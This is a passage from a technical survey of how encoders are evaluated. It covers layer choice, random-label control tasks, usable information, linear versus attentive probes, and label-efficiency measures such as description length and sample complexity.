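The probe scores differ by 0.02 points, while the fine-tuned scores differ by as much as 59 points. Lee and colleagues describe the second encoder as more transferable, which is true for a user with a small tuning budget, but the first encoder is better after the longest recipe. The probe scores don't reflect how sensitive each encoder is to the fine-tuning recipe. The experiment doesn't test whether a linear probe on frozen features would have shown a difference on the car images.

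### Which layer to read

An encoder's last layers adapt to its training task and may discard information that another task needs. SimCLR's projector is one example. Bordes, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *Guillotine Regularization*, found gaps of up to about 30 points on ImageNet between the encoder's output and the projector's output, depending on the method.

Discarding the whole projector, as is usual, isn't always best. When Bordes and colleagues probed SimCLR layer by layer, the encoder's output was best for ImageNet with all its labels, but the projector's first layer was best for satellite images (EuroSAT), synthetic scenes of simple objects (CLEVR), and ImageNet with 1% of the labels. For a supervised network tested on corrupted ImageNet photographs, the error was lowest at the first of three projector layers (58.0%), compared with 59.0% at the last and 63.3% at the encoder's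 output.

Their explanation is that the best layer moves towards the end of the network as the training task gets closer to the test task. To check, they changed SimCLR's matching pairs from two copies of one photograph to two photographs of the same class, and the projector's output then beat the encoder's on ImageNet. The explanation also fits Alain and Bengio's result that probe error fell almost all the way through a ResNet-50, since that network had been trained on the same labels as the probe.

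The pattern extends beyond projectors. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested every layer of several language models on 32 text tasks, including classification and clustering. On nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 points, and the best layer was often near the middle. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained a vision encoder with 2 billion parameters to match images and videos with captions. Its intermediate layers rivalled DINOv2 on spatial tasks such as depth estimation, and a captioning-based encoder on language tasks, but the best layer varied by task. Further training moved the spatial features to the output, and the resulting model set a record of 66.0 on COCO, a standard object-detection benchmark.

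A last-layer score may underestimate how useful an encoder's features are, by an amount that varies between encoders. Searching for the best layers corrects for this only if the search is the same for every encoder and doesn't use the test images. Joining layers also enlarges the probe. Each layer of a small vision transformer outputs vectors of 384 numbers, so a probe on four joined layers takes 1,536 inputs and has four times as many weights as a probe on one layer.

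### Untrained encoders and random labels

Random weights alone can raise a probe's score, so the simplest control is an untrained encoder with the same architecture. The evaluator probes it in the same way, including any search over settings, and the difference between the two scores shows how much training added. That difference can be negative. On one task, an untrained network for TimeCycle, a method that learns from video, beat the trained version.

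A second control tests what the probe can do by itself. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) studied ELMo, a language model that outputs a vector for each word in its context. Probes on these vectors predict a word's part of speech (one of 45 tags, such as singular noun) very accurately, but they might do this by recognising each word and memorising its usual tag.

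To measure that, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "run" draws tag 3, then every "run" in the text has tag 3, whether it is a noun or a verb. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying words and memorising the list. The probe's selectivity is

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, so its selectivity was 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The extra 0.1 points of accuracy came with a much greater ability to memorise, so the second probe's score is weaker evidence that ELMo's vectors encode parts of speech. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and cost only 0.1 points of accuracy. (*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description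 Length* (2020) proposes a different measure that doesn't need such tuning.)

Hewitt and Liang also combined the two controls. They compared linear probes on ELMo's two layers with a linear probe on an untrained version of ELMo, which kept the original word vectors but processed the context with random weights.

| Features | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
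| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

A probe on layer 2 is barely more accurate than one on the untrained version. But individual words are harder to identify from layer 2, so its probe probably relies more on what ELMo learned about context.

However, low selectivity doesn't always mean a bad probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that scored 74.48% on random tags, which made it look like the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Its explanation is that features can contain the information needed to predict even random labels. If the features clearly identify each word, even a modest probe can learn which random tag goes with each word. Selectivity is therefore useful for judging a claim about what an encoder represents, but it is a poor way to rank encoders for use, because users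 may want features that identify the input.

Control labels also have to match a shortcut that the probe could take. If each photograph gets its own random label, every probe will be at chance on new images, because photographs don't recur as words do. An evaluator of medical scans could instead give each hospital a random label, to see how easily the probe picks up where a scan was made. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether transplanting a language model's internal state will recover the right answer, which happens more often for states from early in the reasoning. One control therefore gives each position in the reasoning a random label, and another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position.

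The control probe also needs the same capacity and training budget as the real one. *Refit the Probe* (2026) matched both. On a task with two possible answers, its control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

### What a report must state

The two protocols that ranked MAE and data2vec 2.0 in opposite orders differ on almost every setting, and readers need to know each setting in this table.

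| Setting | Lowe and colleagues' protocol | I-JEPA's protocol, as rebuilt |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Last | Last, or last four joined |
| Vector | Class token or patch average | Class token or patch average |
| Normalisation | Always | With or without |
| Solver | AdamW | LARS |
| Batch size and epochs | 1,024 and 20 | 16,384 and 50 |
| Learning rates tried | 5 | 3 |
| Weight decay | 0.0005 to 0.008 | 0 or 0.0005 |
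| Image changes in training | Crops, flips, colour | Crops, flips |
| Probes per type of vector | Best of 25 | Best of 24 |

A report should also state

- which images the evaluator used to choose the settings,
- whether each encoder's weights are the official ones or a reproduction,
- the score of an untrained encoder under the same protocol, and
- how much the score varies when pretraining is repeated with a new random seed.

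Variation across seeds can be large. Over three seeds, Lowe and colleagues' small I-JEPA encoders averaged 51.5% with a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 0.2 points for MAE. If two papers leave out these details, a gap of a point or two between their scores is little reason to prefer either encoder.

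## Choosing how much the trained readout may learn

A linear probe cannot use information that an encoder's features contain in a nonlinear form, such as the label x2 in representation C. It also misses information lost when the evaluator reduces the encoder's many patch vectors to one. Either problem can make a good encoder rank below a worse one. A more powerful readout can recover the information, but the more a readout can learn, the harder it is to tell whether a high score is due to the encoder.

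### Usable information

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) starts with the example of an intercepted coded message. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much one variable reveals about another, is high between the message and the sender's plans because unlimited computation could break the code. But the message is useless to a reader who lacks the computation to break it.

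Their measure therefore begins by fixing a family V of allowed predictors, such as all linear probes. Each predictor f takes an input x and returns a probability for every label y. The usable information that X gives about Y is

$$I_V(X \to Y) = H_V(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_V(Y \mid X), \qquad H_V(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in V} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average cross-entropy that any predictor in the allowed set V can reach when predicting Y given X. H_V(Y | ∅) is the lowest that any of them can reach without X. The difference, H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X), measures how much X helps. If V contains every possible predictor, this difference equals the mutual information between X and Y.

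In the four-point example, guessing x2 without a representation gives a loss of 1 bit. A linear probe on C does no better than a coin toss, so C has 0 bits of linearly usable information about x2, while A has 1 bit. If the readout can multiply two coordinates, both have 1 bit of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) likewise notes that when a representation encodes labels in a highly nonlinear form, the total information can be high while the usable information is low.

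Processing can't increase mutual information, but it can increase usable information, which is the reason to train an encoder. This also means that every ranking of encoders depends on V. Allowing every predictor doesn't remove the bias introduced by choosing V, since any two encoders that preserve the whole input would then tie with each other and with the raw pixels.

A larger V also makes accurate estimation harder. Xu and colleagues give a bound on the error of an estimate from N labelled examples. This bound grows with the richness of V and typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N.

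### What each readout tests

| Readout | What it trains | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| k-NN | Nothing | Do inputs with the same label already lie close together? |
| Linear | One layer on one vector | Can flat boundaries separate the classes? |
| Small neural network | One or two hidden layers on one vector | Can a short nonlinear computation recover the label from that vector? |
| Attentive | A weighting of the patch vectors, then a linear layer | Do the patch vectors contain the label, if the readout can choose among them? |
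| Partial fine-tuning | The encoder's last layers and a linear layer | Are the earlier layers useful once the last ones adapt? |
| Full fine-tuning | Every weight | Is the encoder a good starting point for this task? |

The order only roughly follows increasing capacity. For example, a k-NN probe solves the four-point problem that a linear probe cannot solve. A small neural network applied to an averaged vector can have more weights than an attentive probe and still be unable to recover the information that averaging removed.

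Speech research has had the same problem with fixed readouts. *Speech Self-Supervised Representations Benchmarking* (Zaiem, Kemiche and colleagues, 2023) noted that most benchmarks had added tasks but kept a single readout design. It tested how results change with the readout design and argued for larger readouts.

### Masked autoencoders

The best-known reversal dates from 2021, when He and colleagues compared their masked autoencoder (MAE) with earlier methods. The fine-tuned scores below come from their paper. *Stare at What You See* (2022) collected the linear scores from the original papers. All scores are for a base-size vision transformer on ImageNet.

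| Encoder | Linear probe (%) | Fine-tuned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DINO | 78.2 | 82.8 |
| MoCo v3 | 76.7 | 83.2 |
| MAE | 68.0 | 83.6 |

The order of the three encoders reverses completely between linear probing and fine-tuning. Architecture explains much of the gap between linear and fine-tuned scores in wider comparisons, but it can't explain this reversal because all three encoders share the same one. The fine-tuned scores are close together, and the same network trained from scratch reached 82.3%, so pretraining added only 0.5 to 1.3 points. The evidence for MAE was stronger at the large size, where it scored 85.9% after fine-tuning, compared with 84.1% for MoCo v3.

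To see how much adaptation MAE needed, He and colleagues then fine-tuned only part of the large encoder. Its linear score was 73.5%. Also training half of the last block raised accuracy to 79.1%, and training the whole block raised it to 81.0%. That half-block processes each vector separately, so 5.6 of the 7.5 points came from training a part that moves no information between patches. MoCo v3 had a higher linear score than MAE, but it fell behind when one block was trained, and it was 2.6 points behind when four were.

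He and colleagues' experiments with MAE's decoder suggest why linear-probe and fine-tuning results can differ. With a one-block decoder, MAE scored 65.5% under a linear probe and 84.8% after fine-tuning. With eight blocks, it scored 73.5% and 84.9%. Their explanation is that when the decoder is too shallow to turn abstract features back into pixels, the encoder's last layers do it instead. A linear probe uses those specialised layers unchanged, while fine-tuning can repurpose them. A developer who relied on the linear probe would have rejected the one-block decoder, even though it trained in three-quarters of the time and was about as accurate after fine-tuning.

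### Attentive probing, step by step

A base-size vision transformer typically cuts an image into 196 patches and outputs a vector of 768 numbers for each. Neither the class token nor the average of the patch vectors is a good single input for probing an encoder like MAE, whose training loss applies only to patches.

Averaging over patches can make a small object hard to detect. Suppose a feature equals 1 on the four patches that show a bird and 0 on the other 192, with independent, equal noise on every patch. Averaging all 196 patches shrinks the signal to about 0.02 and divides the noise by 14. A weighting that selects only the four bird patches keeps the signal at 1 and halves the noise, so its signal-to-noise ratio is seven times as high.

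An attentive probe learns such a weighting from the labels. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) compares many designs and proposes a simple one called efficient probing. It works as follows, where the columns of the matrix X are the patch vectors.

1. Take the dot product of each patch vector with a learned vector u_j, called a query. This gives every patch a score.
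2. Apply softmax to the scores, which gives weights a_j = softmax(Xᵀu_j) that sum to 1 over the patches.
3. Compute the weighted sum of the patch vectors and multiply it by a learned matrix W_j, giving y_j = W_j X a_j.
4. Repeat with M different queries and join the results into one vector.
5. Train a linear classifier on that vector, together with the queries and matrices, while the encoder stays frozen.

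The weights differ from image to image, so the readout as a whole is not linear in the features. With 32 queries on a base-size encoder, it still has only 1.4 million parameters, compared with 0.8 million for a linear probe and 87 million for full fine-tuning. The queries account for about 25,000 of the 1.4 million, the matrices for 590,000 and the ImageNet classifier for 769,000.

### What attention recovers

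The table gives some of the ImageNet results from *Attention, Please!* as percentages. SimMIM reconstructs pixels, as MAE does, and DiT is an image generator. CLIP and SigLIP were trained to match images with text, while DINOv2 and DINOv3 combine a DINO-style loss with masked prediction.

| Encoder | k-NN | Linear | Attentive | Gain over linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT, extra large | 8.3 | 32.7 | 57.0 | 24.3 |
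| SimMIM, base | 15.1 | 51.5 | 65.1 | 13.6 |
| MAE, base | 46.1 | 67.7 | 75.6 | 7.9 |
| BYOL, ResNet-50 | 64.8 | 74.3 | 75.1 | 0.8 |
| DINO, base | 76.1 | 77.3 | 77.8 | 0.5 |
| CAPI, large | 76.7 | 81.5 | 83.6 | 2.1 |
| CLIP, large | 77.2 | 82.3 | 83.4 | 1.1 |
| SigLIP, large | 83.7 | 84.1 | 86.1 | 2.0 |
| DINOv2, large | 83.5 | 85.2 | 85.6 | 0.4 |
| DINOv3, large | 85.3 | 86.6 | 87.1 | 0.5 |

Encoders whose training did not optimize a summary vector gain the most. Size also matters, since MAE gains 17.2 points at the small size but only 3.3 at the large size. The choice of readout makes little difference for DINOv3.

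Some encoders change places when attentive probes replace linear ones. MAE overtakes BYOL by only 0.5 points, and CAPI overtakes CLIP by only 0.2. The change is clearer for SigLIP, which goes from 1.1 points behind DINOv2 to 0.5 ahead. It seems fairer to conclude that linear probes exaggerated several gaps than that attentive probes reveal a new best encoder.

Extra weights don't explain the gains. On MAE, replacing the plain average with one learned query added only 768 weights but raised accuracy from 66.7% to about 71.7%. A version with 48 queries and a shorter output vector reached 70.3% with about 0.2 million weights, roughly a quarter as many as the linear probe that scored 67.7%. Replacing a query's weighting with a uniform one tended to reduce accuracy more when the query had concentrated on the labelled object, which fits the bird example.

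Attentive probing doesn't replace adapting the encoder. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only small additions to the encoder's weight matrices. On MAE, the best LoRA setup reached 76.7% with 1.95 million trained weights, and LoRA with an attentive probe reached 77.0% with 0.85 million. Attentive probing, which chooses among patches, apparently fixes a different shortcoming from LoRA, which changes what the patches contain.

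### CAPI and the pooling question

An attentive probe is the default for some encoders. Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues (2025) introduced CAPI in *Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling*. CAPI groups patch features into clusters and trains an encoder to predict the clusters of hidden patches. This training doesn't produce a summary of the whole image, so they chose an attentive probe for classification. The probe for their large encoder has about 3.1 million weights, three times as many as a linear probe but only 1% as many as the encoder.

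Darcet and colleagues also tried pooling without labels. During pretraining, CAPI's predictor network gathers information from visible patches to predict the hidden ones. The team averaged the output of the predictor's first attention layer and trained a linear probe on the result.

| Readout on CAPI | ImageNet (%) | iNaturalist 2021 (%) | SUN397 scenes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average of patches | 77.1 | 49.1 | 73.3 |
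| Linear, predictor pooling | 81.1 | 69.6 | 77.4 |
| Attentive | 83.8 | 81.2 | 75.6 |

On ImageNet, label-free pooling recovers 4.0 points of the 6.7-point gap between the linear and attentive probes. That part of the gap can't come from the attentive probe learning the task, because the pooling uses no labels. On SUN397, the attentive probe scored below the better linear probe, perhaps because it overfitted.

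CAPI's abstract attributes its 83.8% to "simple linear probes", but that score comes from the attentive probe. Anyone who compares it with another encoder's linear score will overrate CAPI by several points. The comparison within the paper is fair because every encoder got the same readout, with MAE scoring 79.4% and data2vec 2.0 scoring 80.1%.

*Suppressing Non-Semantic Noise in Masked Image Modeling Representations* (Hjelkrem-Tan, Aasan and colleagues, 2026) reports a third set of CAPI scores. Probing the average of the patch vectors gave 63.1% for CAPI and 66.4% for DINO, while an attentive probe gave 81.8% for CAPI and 72.6% for DINO. Part of that reversal comes from the choice of vector, because DINO trains its class token, and a linear probe on that token scores about 77%. CAPI's encoder is also larger than DINO's.

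In the results above, CAPI's linear scores range from 63.1% to 81.5%, while its attentive scores range only from 81.8% to 83.8%. (Different pretraining data can move the attentive score outside this range. A large CAPI encoder that Darcet and colleagues trained on photographs of places scored 79.2%.) Some spread is expected because the papers used different training settings and possibly different released weights. But attentive scores seem to depend much less on the evaluator's choice of pooling.

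### Flaws that a trained readout hides

Hjelkrem-Tan and colleagues mainly study a flaw that trained readouts conceal. They found that some of the strongest feature directions in masked-prediction encoders encode position, which these encoders must track to predict hidden patches. One direction separates left from right, another separates top from bottom, and both respond similarly to photographs and synthetic noise. DINO, which doesn't use masked prediction, lacks this pattern.

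SOAP, the proposed remedy, needs no training. It finds the directions that respond alike to real and meaningless images and removes most of their contribution. SOAP was tested on CAPI with TokenCut, a method that separates an object from its background by comparing raw patch vectors. On one dataset, it raised the overlap between the predicted and true object regions from 66% to 78%. For MAE, it improved a k-NN probe that votes patch by patch from 59.3% to 60.6% on ImageNet.

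Removing position information changed linear and attentive scores by 0.1 points or less for every encoder, because a trained layer can learn to ignore position. Leaving it in is harmless to a user who will train such a layer, but someone who searches for similar patches by comparing raw vectors will get false matches between patches that merely share a location. k-NN is the more informative test for that use, even though it is the weaker readout.

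In other cases k-NN is too strict. De Lorenci, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Channel-Adaptive Self-Supervised Learning*, studied microscope images whose channels each show a different stained part of the cell. Their encoder, DINO BoC, processes each channel separately and joins the resulting vectors. They compared it with HyperNet, a supervised network, using F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. The tasks included conditions absent from the labelled training set, such as new cell types.

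| Readout | HyperNet | DINO BoC |
|---|---|---|
| Single nearest neighbour | 53.7 | 51.6 |
| Linear probe | 65.4 | 67.9 |

De Lorenci and colleagues give two reasons for the change. First, DINO BoC's features group images by cell type before protein location, so an image's nearest neighbour often shares its cell type but not its protein location. Second, locating a protein requires relating its channel to the others, and distance in the joined vector does this poorly because it counts every channel, relevant or not. A linear probe can reweight the channels. Using one raised DINO BoC's average on the protein tasks from 43.0 to 74.9, though HyperNet still led with 82.9.

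The DINO BoC and HyperNet encoders stayed the same while the readout changed, so which one looked better depended only on the readout. The result doesn't show that self-supervision beats supervision, because DINO BoC was trained on 7.7 million images and HyperNet on about 100,000 labelled ones.

### When the readout learns the task

The usual objection to strong readouts is that they can solve the task themselves. *Pareto Probing* (Pimentel, Saphra and colleagues, 2020) argues that, under weak assumptions, a language model's vectors for a sentence contain as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does. The accuracy of the best possible readout therefore depends on the sentence and reveals nothing about the model.

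One reply is to compare each score with that of an untrained encoder under the same readout. Major, Razmadze and Shavit (2026) did this in *When Does Self-Supervised Learning Transfer to Time-Series Tasks?* for seven self-supervised methods, all using the same eight-layer transformer. The control was an untrained frozen encoder for the two frozen readouts and the same network trained from scratch for fine-tuning. The table shows how often the pretrained encoder beat its control across all pairs of method and dataset.

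| Task | Linear | Small neural network | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection (event-wise F1) | 94% | 97% | 69% |
| Classification (accuracy) | 46% | 40% | 67% |
| Forecasting (squared error) | 18% | 31% | 9% |

Pretraining usually made forecasts worse, whichever readout was used. Detecting this requires a control, because a pretrained network can forecast well after fine-tuning and still do worse than one trained from scratch. In classification, pretrained encoders beat their controls less than half the time when frozen, but two-thirds of the time when fine-tuned.

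The controls show what pretraining added under each readout, but they don't make the rankings agree. A diffusion-trained encoder lost to an untrained one at forecasting with a linear readout. With a small neural network on top, it had the lowest error on about 90% of the datasets. LeJEPA was best on five of nine classification datasets under a linear probe and on only two after fine-tuning. (These were small encoders, with 128 features per patch, so the pattern may differ in larger ones.)

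Another reply, from Pimentel and colleagues, is to report accuracy together with the readout's complexity. They first show that simplicity alone is no better a criterion than accuracy alone. With very simple probes, vectors that only identify each word almost always beat those of BERT, a language model that takes context into account, and so did random vectors. A word's identity is the best single clue to its part of speech, and a simple probe can use little else.

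For linear probes, they vary complexity by adding a penalty to the training loss:

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(t_i \mid h_i) + \lambda \lVert W \rVert_*$$

Here h_i is a word's vector, t_i its correct label, and W the probe's weight matrix. The penalty ‖W‖_* is the sum of W's singular values, and a larger λ pushes the probe to use fewer independent directions in the features. To compare readouts of different kinds, they measure complexity as accuracy on the training set after shuffling its labels, which shows how much a readout can memorise. (Unlike selectivity, this method keeps accuracy and memorisation separate.)

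Each encoder then gets a curve showing the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. This curve is called the Pareto frontier, and no other probe is both simpler and more accurate than a probe on it. The area under the curve, up to a fixed complexity, gives a single score. Pimentel and colleagues advise against reporting this score without the curve.

The curves didn't help when the task was too easy. On part-of-speech labels, fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every context, did better than BERT. The contextual models had a clear advantage only on full dependency parsing, which requires working out how all the words in a sentence depend on one another.

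The MAE results form a curve of this kind if complexity is measured by the number of trained weights. Efficient probing reached 70.3% with 0.2 million weights, 74.9% with 0.75 million and 75.6% with 1.4 million. If one encoder's curve lies above another's throughout, the ranking holds for every readout tested. If the curves cross, the ranking depends on the readout, so researchers need to state which one they used when they claim that one encoder is better. The number of weights is only a rough measure of complexity, though, because a small attentive probe can compute functions that a larger linear probe can't.

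Capacity also has to fit the number of labels. *Masked Siamese Networks for Label-Efficient Learning* (2022) fine-tuned the last block of MAE encoders on very small labelled sets. This generally helped, but the largest encoder overfitted and performed at chance in all three settings tested, so only a linear probe was usable.

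## Choosing how many labelled examples to allow

Changing the number of labels can reverse a ranking even when the readout's design stays the same. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* reports results for deep classifiers trained on frozen features using 1% to 100% of ImageNet's labels. The features came from three encoders: CPC, which learns by predicting the features of image patches from those of nearby patches; AMDIM, another contrastive method; and BigBiGAN, an image generator. For comparison, a ResNet-200 learned directly from pixels. The table gives top-5 accuracy, the percentage of images whose correct category is among the five the classifier rates most probable.

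| Input | 1% of labels | 5% | 10% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 44.1 | 75.2 | 83.9 | 93.1 | 95.2 |
| BigBiGAN features | 55.2 | 73.7 | 78.8 | 85.5 | 87.0 |
| AMDIM features | 67.4 | 81.8 | 85.8 | 91.0 | 92.2 |
| CPC features | 77.1 | 87.5 | 90.5 | 95.0 | 96.2 |

With 1% of the labels, about 13 images per category, all three encoders beat the network trained on pixels by at least 11 points. BigBiGAN falls behind that network at 5% and AMDIM at 50%. An evaluator who tested only at 1% would conclude that all three encoders were worth using, but only CPC is still ahead at 100%.

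### The loss-data curve

Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, propose comparing representations by their whole loss curves. For each combination of representation, readout and task, they train the readout on increasingly large labelled sets and plot its validation loss, L(n), against the number of labels, n. Most scores for a representation are simple functions of this curve.

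| Measure | Where it lies on the curve | What the evaluator fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Validation loss | Height at n labels | Number of labels |
| Mutual information | Label entropy minus the height as n goes to infinity | Nothing, but the readout must be able to represent any relation |
| Description length | Area under the curve from 0 to n | Number of labels |
| ε sample complexity | Smallest n at which the height is ε or less | Target loss |
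| Surplus description length | Area between the curve and a horizontal line at ε | Target loss |

If two curves cross, the ranking by validation loss reverses at the crossing. Whitney and colleagues illustrate this with a parity task. Each input x is a string of d random bits, and a hidden string s picks out some of the positions. The label is 1 if an odd number of the picked bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. One representation is the raw string x, and the other is a single bit z, a copy of the label that is wrong with probability α.

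Suppose d is 100 and α is 0.1. A readout on z can repeat z, which is right 90% of the time regardless of the number of labels. A readout on x has to recover s. Each labelled string gives one equation about s, so Gaussian elimination (the usual method for solving simultaneous equations) can find s once there are 100 independent equations.

It can deduce the label of a new string only if that string is a sum, modulo 2, of strings it has already seen. Sums of 90 independent strings produce 2^90 of the 2^100 possible strings, or about one in a thousand. With 99 they produce half, and with 100 they produce all of them. Accuracy on x therefore stays near 50% until n is almost d, then jumps to 100%, and the ranking flips at that point.

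The flip also requires a suitable readout. If s selects two or more positions, a linear probe on x never does better than chance on average, for the same reason it could not learn x1x2 from representation A.

### Description length

A single validation loss doesn't show how many labelled examples the readout needed to reach it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* captures both by measuring how many bits it takes to send the labels when the sender and receiver already have the features.

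1. Alice sends the first t_1 labels without any model, at a cost of log₂ K bits each, where K is the number of classes.
2. Alice and Bob each train the same probe on the labels sent so far, from the same random starting weights, so they end up with identical probes.
3. Alice encodes the next block of labels using the probe's predictions. A label to which the probe gives probability p costs −log₂ p bits.
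4. They retrain on everything sent so far, and repeat until no labels remain.

The total, called the online codelength, is

$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1 \log_2 K + \sum_{b=2}^{S}\ \sum_{j=t_{b-1}+1}^{t_b} \log_2 \frac{1}{p_b(y_j \mid x_j)}$$

where block b ends at label t_b, t_S is the size of the dataset, and p_b(y_j | x_j) is the probability that the probe trained on all the labels before block b gives to the correct label of example j. Each block costs its number of labels times the probe's average loss on them, so the sum approximates the area under the loss-data curve. In the paper's experiments the blocks end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% of the data and so on, roughly doubling each time, which means training only ten probes.

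This measure penalizes a complicated readout without counting its weights. A readout that needs many examples predicts badly at first, so those early labels take many bits to send. In the parity task, with one label per block, sending the labels given x eventually takes exactly 100 bits in total, the length of s, because the label of each of the 100 independent strings takes one bit and the other labels take none. Given z, every label takes 0.469 bits, the entropy of a 10% error. The two totals are equal at about 213 labels. The ranking by description length therefore also reverses, but only after about twice as many labels as the ranking by accuracy.

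The experiments use Hewitt and Liang's random-tag control, which assigns each word an arbitrary part of speech. On ELMo's context-free word vectors, a probe with two hidden layers scored 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, so by accuracy the features seem to encode the random tags better. But the codelength was shorter for the real tags, at 173 kilobits compared with 302 for the random ones. Of the ten probe designs tested, eight had higher accuracy on the random tags, but all ten had a shorter codelength for the real tags.

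Codelength also separated ELMo's two contextual layers more reliably than accuracy did. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one random seed (97.48% to 97.31%) but less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). The codelengths, 96 and 115 kilobits in the main run, kept the same order across five seeds.

In an alternative, the variational code, Alice sends the probe's weights explicitly, at a precision chosen to minimise the total message length. Training also removes unneeded units. On the context-free vectors, the two hidden layers shrank from 1,000 units each to 33 and 49 for the real tags, but only to 214 and 137 for the random ones. The two codes gave similar results, so in this case a task that needed few labels also needed only a small probe. The online code is easier to adopt because it uses an ordinary probe.

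### Fixing the target instead of the label count

Description length still depends on n, and it gives a ranking even if no representation yet supports a useful classifier. Whitney and colleagues therefore fix the loss that counts as solving the task, ε, and measure what it takes to reach it. The ε sample complexity is the number of labels needed:

$$m_{\varepsilon\text{SC}} = \min\{\, n : L(n) \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

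The surplus description length counts only the loss above the target:

$$m_{\text{SDL}} = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \max\left(0,\; L(n) - \varepsilon\right)$$

Both definitions average L(n) over random draws of the labelled set. Their values can stay the same as the evaluator collects more labels, because labels beyond the point where the curve reaches ε don't change them.

To estimate the surplus, an evaluator

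- trains the readout at 10 to 20 sizes spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, with several random subsets at each size,
- averages the validation losses,
- multiplies each average's excess over ε by the distance to the next size, and adds up the results.

This slightly overstates the area because a falling curve is highest at the left edge of each interval. To estimate the sample complexity, the evaluator finds the first interval in which the curve drops below ε and can then divide that interval more finely. If the loss is still above ε at the largest size, the evaluator should report both results as lower bounds.

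Whitney and colleagues prove that their search for the sample complexity works with high probability, but the proof asks for a lot of training. With ε at 0.1, three rounds of search and 95% confidence, it calls for about 1,400 independent training sets at every size. Their own experiment on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, used eight subsets per size. (The proof tests each probe on a single example, so a real test set should reduce the number considerably.)

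That experiment compared three representations, using a readout with two hidden layers of 512 units:

- the last hidden layer of a small network trained with labels on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of ten kinds of object,
- the raw pixels, and
- eight numbers per image from a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network trained to compress and regenerate the digits.

| Measure | CIFAR features | Pixels | VAE |
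|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 60 labels | 0.88 | 1.54 | 0.70 |
| Description length, 60 labels | 123 | 147 | 94 |
| Loss with 31,936 labels | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Description length, 31,936 labels | 2,165 | 5,002 | 4,898 |
| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | 3,395 | 31,936 | more than 31,936 |
| Surplus description length, ε = 0.1 | 261 | 1,837 | more than 1,705 |

The VAE has the lowest loss with 60 labels but the highest with 31,936. This is probably because its eight numbers are enough to group most digits, which helps when labels are scarce, but leave out details needed for the hard cases. With 31,936 labels, the VAE's description length is still slightly shorter than the pixels', because the area includes its lower loss at small label counts.

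With a target of 0.1 and only 60 labels, the sample complexity would be "more than 60" for all three, which is more accurate than ranking them. With all the data, the CIFAR features clearly come first. The surplus doesn't determine the order of the other two because the VAE's figure is only a lower bound. The true value would be infinite if the VAE's loss never reached 0.1.

The sample complexities are approximate, because each is the first size tested at which the loss was low enough. Successive sizes differed by a factor of about 1.57, so the true value is between about 2,170 and 3,395 labels for the CIFAR features, and between about 20,400 and 31,936 for the pixels. The CIFAR features therefore need between 6 and 15 times fewer labels than the pixels.

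Whitney and colleagues found similar reversals on the part-of-speech task, comparing ELMo's context-free word vectors (layer 0) with its two contextual layers.

| Measure | Layer 0 | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss with 461 labels | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| Description length, 461 labels | 885 | 1,009 | 1,018 |
| Loss with 474,838 labels | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.09 |
| Description length, 474,838 labels | 92,403 | 52,649 | 65,469 |
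| Labels needed for a loss of 0.1 | more than 474,838 | 237,967 | 474,838 |

Layer 0 has the shortest description length at the small size and by far the longest at the large one. The last row also distinguishes the contextual layers better than the loss does. Their final losses differ by only 0.01, but layer 2 needed about twice as many labels to reach the target. The comparison took about an hour on one graphics processor, since only the probes had to be trained repeatedly.

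### Do linear scores predict accuracy with few labels?

*Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* claims only that linear-probe accuracy is "not always predictive" of accuracy when labels are scarce. Whitney and colleagues cite it as having found that the two are "largely uncorrelated".

The evidence comes from variants of CPC that predicted patches in one, two or all four directions. Predicting in more directions raised linear accuracy and consistently raised accuracy with few labels. But among the variants that predicted in two directions and differed in other details, such as normalisation and augmentation, linear accuracy explained only 17% of the variance in low-label accuracy (R² = 0.17, p = 0.36).

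This is too little data to show that the two are unrelated. Assuming a standard two-sided test, that R² and p-value imply about seven models. With so few, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from about −0.5 to 0.9, so a strong positive relationship is still possible.

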